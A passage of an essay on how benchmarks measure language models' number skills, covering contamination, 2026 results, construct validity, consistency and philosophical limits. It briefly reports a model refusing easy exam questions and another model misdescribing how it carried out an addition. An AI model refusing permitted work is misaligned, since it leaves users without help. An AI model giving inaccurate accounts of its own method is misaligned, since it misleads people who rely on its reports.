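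The two sets differ in format as well as age, since one has word problems and the other has bare expressions. The completed questions are therefore stronger evidence of contamination than the comparison of rewards. They cover only MATH-500 and competition problems, so they don't show whether GSM8K had leaked into the same models' training data.

### Results from 2026

Ni's survey of August 2026 tested three models, all since superseded, on bare and worded tasks. In the table, "in context" means arithmetic set in a passage of text, and the last column covers GSM-Symbolic problems with an extra clause that adds to the calculation.

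| Model | Number Cookbook, in-domain | NumericBench, bare | NumericBench, in context | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-Symbolic, extra clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 84.2% | 84.8% | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 71.0% | 73.2% | 75.7% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 26.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4% | 77.2% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 56.3% |

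GPT-5.4 came last on *Number Cookbook*, which presents numbers without surrounding text, and first on GSM-Symbolic. Gemini 3 with minimal thinking came first on *Number Cookbook* and last on GSM-Symbolic. Ni concludes that skill with bare numbers only partly carries over to numbers in text.

But GPT-5.4 also led on NumericBench's bare arithmetic, and each model's scores on the bare and in-context versions were within about 2 points of each other, so putting a sum into words made little difference there. The reversal may be due more to other differences between the benchmarks, such as *Number Cookbook*'s fractions, scientific notation and digit tasks.

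The 26.4% for Gemini 3 is especially doubtful as a measure of skill. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model from 2024, got 40.1% on GSM-Symbolic in the original study. The marking program may have misread the form of Gemini's answers, as it did with GPT-OSS-20B's scientific notation. Under Mirzadeh and colleagues' prompt, for example, the model should give its final answer at the end. A program that takes the last number in a reply would mark a correct answer wrong if the model then added a remark containing another number. Ni does not report how the program extracted the answers or how many problems it marked. Claude's results are also odd, because it scored about 10 points higher on the problems with an extra clause, which should be harder.

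*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) documents its method more fully. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten variants of each of the 100 templates, with the original eight solved examples. It took the last number in each reply as the answer. The paper describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning models now score too high for it to be useful in comparing them. This description is hard to reconcile with Ni's 75.7% for the same Claude model.

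Its main subject was a different change, adding a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In the original study's best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1% on problems like this.

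The original problems of this kind were not public, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones. The models' scores again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the added details to be irrelevant, and on those problems scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. Many of the earlier errors may therefore have been reasonable readings of ambiguous questions. But GPT-5.5 may have removed the problems that language models tend to misread, so the test would be more convincing with human judges.

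### What a drop can prove

A drop in score too large to be chance shows that the score on the published problems overstated how well the model solves the same problems with new numbers, but it doesn't show why. To attribute the drop to memorised answers, a tester also has to keep the new numbers about the same size as the old ones, or check that the calculations in the failed attempts were correct. To attribute it to poor planning, the tester has to find the mistake in the plan, as Shrestha and colleagues tried to do.

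The size of the drop is also a poor measure of how much a model has memorised. Suppose a model can solve a share s of new problems, and has also memorised the answers to a share m of the published ones, regardless of their difficulty. Then:

Score on published problems = s + m × (1 − s)

If a model has memorised a share m of the published answers and can solve a share s of new problems, its score drops by m × (1 − s) on new problems. For a given m, the drop shrinks as s rises. A model that has memorised half of the published answers and can solve 40% of new problems will drop by 30 points. If it can solve 95%, the same amount of memorisation produces a drop of only 2.5 points, which a test with 100 originals can't reliably detect. The lack of a drop in GPT-4o therefore doesn't show that GSM8K was absent from its training data.

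A model can also keep its score on new numbers by memorising the sequence of operations. Every version of the toy problem has the same wording, so a model that had learned to add the first three numbers and subtract the total from the fourth would solve them all. Problems written from scratch, such as those in GSM1k, are a better test of planning because the model has to work out which operations to use.

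## When does a score justify saying that a model understands numbers?

If a model gets 95% of a random sample of new arithmetic problems right, it should get about 95% of other problems of the same kind right. To say that it understands numbers, we must also assume that the problems are hard to solve without that understanding and that they represent number problems in general. We must also assume that the result would hold if the problems were worded differently, and that the model's success would carry over to other number tasks.

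### From a score to an ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence of what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such an estimate, a reader may not realise that a score of 95% on 100 problems is compatible with a true accuracy from about 89% to 98%. The review's percentages are also approximate, because pairs of experts who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

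A test can miss part of the ability it is meant to measure, or it can also measure other abilities. A model can compare most pairs of four-digit numbers by their first digits, so a high score on that task requires little grasp of size. GSM8K has the second problem, because it is meant to measure mathematical reasoning but also requires a model to read well and calculate correctly. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression, which the marking program would then evaluate. On the problem about Judy's dance classes, a model would then get the mark for setting up the calculation correctly, even if it couldn't work out the total. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but think that calling it a measure of "logical reasoning" needs more justification.

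The specific problems in a benchmark matter as much as their type. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on whatever questions were easily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME competition, which doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

### Does one number task predict another?

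If several tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this convergent validity. The scores should also agree less with tests of different abilities, which is discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both ideas to benchmarks and expresses them with a latent factor model. In its simplest form, this is:

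Score on test i = λᵢ × ability + errorᵢ

Here λᵢ is how strongly test i depends on the shared ability, and the error term is specific to that test. If numeracy were a single ability that largely determined scores on every number task, models would rank in much the same order on all of them.

Ni's results don't show such an order. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 on *Number Cookbook*, but on one of NumericBench's sets of number lists it scored 33.9% against GPT-5.4's 98.3%. Even the ability to compare two numbers seemed to depend on the type of number. Claude stayed at least 90% accurate on much longer decimals than the other models did, while GPT-5.4 was strong on whole numbers. Three models are too few to estimate how closely the tasks are related, and a score as low as 33.9% may partly reflect trouble with the format. But these results don't support using one number task as a measure of general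 numeracy.

### Right once or right every time

A single score also doesn't show whether a model fails the same questions every time or makes occasional errors across all of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without tools.

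From these runs, they estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four versions four times. For a question that the model got right c times out of six, the chance that four tries are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from n. A question's score is the share of these choices in which all four runs are correct, and the family's score is the product of the scores for its four questions. This measure is harsh because a model that makes one mistake in the 24 runs, six for each question, scores 5/15, or 33%, for that family.

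These are some of the results from November 2026, with each model at its highest tested reasoning setting:

| Model | One try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, mathematical and rule-based tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% |

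Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right. About 4 points of its shortfall came from refusals, which don't reflect ability.

If mistakes were independent, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because it got nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Other models were less consistent. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

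A model that lacked a concept should fail all four versions of a question that needs it. But among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the four-version sets with any mistake had a mistake in only one version. Different models also tended to fail the same version, which suggests that something about that version caused the mistakes.

The exam is only partly a test of numeracy. Three of the 136 families test plain arithmetic, and five test ideas such as size and units. Another 12 require counting objects in pictures, and miscounting accounted for 23% of all wrong answers. More reasoning barely helped with counting, so those mistakes probably came from how the models processed the pictures. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks.

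### Do failures show that grounding is missing?

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. A system that can only relate symbols to other symbols seems to have no way to learn what any of them mean, like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Ni builds on this idea and argues that language models make elementary mistakes because they process numbers as pieces of text rather than as values.

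The best evidence for this view is that accuracy changes with the tokenizer, the script and the notation, none of which should matter to a system that works with the values themselves. Ni also argues that understanding requires both procedural and representational grounding, because a model could carry out addition perfectly while treating the numbers as meaningless marks.

Ni's representational grounding is less demanding than Harnad's grounding, because a model's internal states could preserve the order and size of numbers without connecting any of them to a thing in the world. Judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9 therefore shows that a model handles decimals unreliably, but not that it lacks grounding in Harnad's sense. The model may even hold the right information and fail to use it. Yuchi and colleagues, for instance, could usually identify the larger of two numbers by probing the internal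 states of models that often answered wrongly.

Numbers may also need less grounding outside text than a word such as "red". Much of what we know about 7 is how it relates to other numbers, and text is full of those relations. Grounding matters more when a number measures something. Anyone who had pictured the carpenter's 11 boards would have rejected Mistral Small 4's total of 3,630 metres. But most of the systems in that study rarely made such mistakes, so the mistakes are not an unavoidable result of how language models learn.

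### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that even correct answers can give a false impression of understanding, because tests designed for people depend on how people go wrong. A teacher can judge whether a child understands column addition from a few well-chosen sums, because children misunderstand it in a few familiar ways, such as forgetting to carry. A child with one of these misunderstandings would get at least one of the sums wrong.

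The argument can be put formally. An interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant statement as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S with this property:

If a person's f agrees with f* on every question in S, then f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly in other cases. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. Keystone questions are a valid test of language models if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do.

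This condition can fail for addition. Barman and colleagues' version of Lucie-7B added numbers of up to 30 digits almost perfectly but usually failed on numbers one or two digits longer. It is hard to imagine a person who could add 30-digit numbers on paper but not 31-digit ones, so no school test would check for this failure. Kelly and colleagues also found that, across 19 kinds of question, the ones people found easier tended to be harder for models (a correlation of −0.64).

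Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 27% of examples, compared with 50% for guessing. They also failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

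None of the concepts were about numbers, but models also show a gap between explaining and doing in arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, but it had used another method. A model can also misjudge when a method applies. The models in SenseMath saw shortcuts in nearly every problem, though some of the benchmark's control problems did have shortcuts.

One weakness of the study is that the researchers did not measure how often people who can define these concepts fail the same tasks. They judged from examples that people would not make such mistakes. Their definition also does not allow for slips, since a single wrong answer makes f differ from f*, whether the model misunderstood the concept or only misapplied it.

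### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why fluent speakers sometimes say things like "I swimmed" or lose track of long sentences, even though they know the grammar. Similarly, most people who understand addition can't add two 50-digit numbers in their heads, because they can't hold that many digits in memory.

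In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should make the same allowance for machines. He gives the example of systems that could solve university-level problems but fail at 1+1+1+1+1+1+1. This absurd-looking mistake may come from a limit on how the system takes in a question or gives its answer. He recommends placing human limits on machines, machine limits on people, or adapting the task to each. For addition, a tester could ask people to say the digits of a long sum from left to right without paper, or let the model write out its working.

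His examples of babies and chimpanzees show that removing a limit can provide evidence for or against an ability. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they probably drop things because they control their hands poorly. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn language.

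To blame a failure on a particular limit, a tester has to name the limit, remove it and see whether the score rises. Otherwise, a defender of language models could blame every failure on some unknown limit. When Singh and Strouse added commas to long numbers, for example, most of GPT-3.5's errors disappeared, so those errors had come from the way the tokenizer split the numbers. But Llama 3.1 70B still failed on long lists when given a plain description of the procedure, so not knowing the method can't have been its only problem.

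Firestone wrote mainly about image recognition, and before today's chatbots existed. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of a related bias called "anthropofabulation", in which researchers score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Humanity's First Exam helps check for this bias by reporting how people scored. With pen and paper but no calculator, they got only 80.3% of the candidate questions right, and they did worst on the mathematical and rule-based ones, at 76%. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four people left one out or added one.

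Even on the questions kept for the final exam, people were right only 90.8% of the time. If one person made independent mistakes at that rate, they would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time, a lower rate than all but one of the 18 models achieved. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people repeatedly, so people's real consistency is unknown. But occasional mistakes alone can't show that a model lacks understanding, unless we are willing to say the same of people.

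### What finite answers can't settle

Even a perfect score leaves room for doubt about how a model reached its answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could be typed in an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

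One reply is that such a machine could not exist. According to *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), the laws of physics limit storage so severely that a memorising machine could keep up a conversation for only a few seconds. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, but a tester deals with actual machines. In arithmetic, Block's worry is realistic for short sums, but as the numbers get longer, a table of answers soon becomes too large to store.

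Block accepted that a machine could think without working as people do. He imagined intelligent Martians who process information quite differently from us, and argued that denying that they think would be chauvinism. By the same reasoning, a model that combines a rough size with a last digit could still understand numbers, even though schools teach another method. But having a general method isn't enough to show understanding. A pocket calculator has one and almost never makes a mistake, but it can't determine whether a problem calls for addition.

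Kripke's puzzle concerns "quus", a rule that matches addition only for numbers below 57. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that if you answer 125 to 68 + 57, Kripke's sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant quus, so you should have answered 5. She allows you perfect knowledge of your past behaviour and thoughts, and asks which fact about them shows that you meant addition. Barman and colleagues connect the puzzle with tests on longer numbers, which makes it sound like a problem that more testing could reduce, but the sceptic's doubt, as the encyclopedia explains it, is more basic.

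Saying that you were always disposed to give the sum doesn't answer the sceptic, because some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, and you have no disposition to add those. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Kripke argues that pointing to a machine whose workings embody addition doesn't help either. The adding procedures in Rivadeneira Quintero's study illustrate the difficulty because they can fail on a long run of 9s. Someone who inspects the weights could call such a procedure a faulty version of addition or a perfect version of some other function.

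Some philosophers respond to the puzzle with more refined accounts of dispositions, and others hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state that we can't explain in other terms. The puzzle applies to people as much as to language models, so it gives no special reason to deny that models understand. A tester can still mark answers, because the question determines which answer is correct. If someone asks for the sum of 68 and 57, 5 is wrong whatever rule produced it.

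A tester can justify a claim such as "this model adds random numbers of up to 30 digits correctly 99% of the time without written steps". Saying that the model understands numbers also implies that it adds when a problem calls for it, recognises the same value in another notation, and notices when a result is far too large. A tester can check each of these separately. If a model does them all consistently with new numbers, and its remaining mistakes shrink when the tester removes a known limit, "understands" is a reasonable description. We accept the same kind of evidence for people, but models need wider checks because they can fail in less familiar ways.

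### Low scores and mathematical ability

Readers can just as easily read too much into a low score. Ni argues that complex mathematics necessarily rests on reliable elementary arithmetic, because one wrong intermediate result can ruin an otherwise flawless chain of reasoning. That is true when every step of a calculation depends on the last, but AI progress in 2026 included a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The same technology still makes elementary mistakes. Bie and colleagues found that leading models of 2025, though not the systems behind the 2026 proofs, added long numbers incorrectly when they had to answer directly.

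Current models' scores also depend heavily on how much the models can reason before answering. On the mathematical and rule-based tasks in Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra's score for getting all 16 answers right was 98.3% at its highest reasoning setting and 57.2% at its lowest. Across the whole exam, it averaged 204 reasoning tokens per question at the highest setting and 14 at the lowest. Someone who saw only the lower score might seriously underestimate what the model can do.

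A low score on adding long numbers in one step is a poor reason to expect a model to fail at mathematics. Few proofs require anyone to add 50-digit numbers that way, and a system looking for a proof can write out its steps and run programs. It can also fail many times, because a proof checker will reject the faulty attempts and one valid proof is enough, whereas a test of long addition usually counts every failure. A low score is still a good reason to give a model a calculator before it does someone's accounts.
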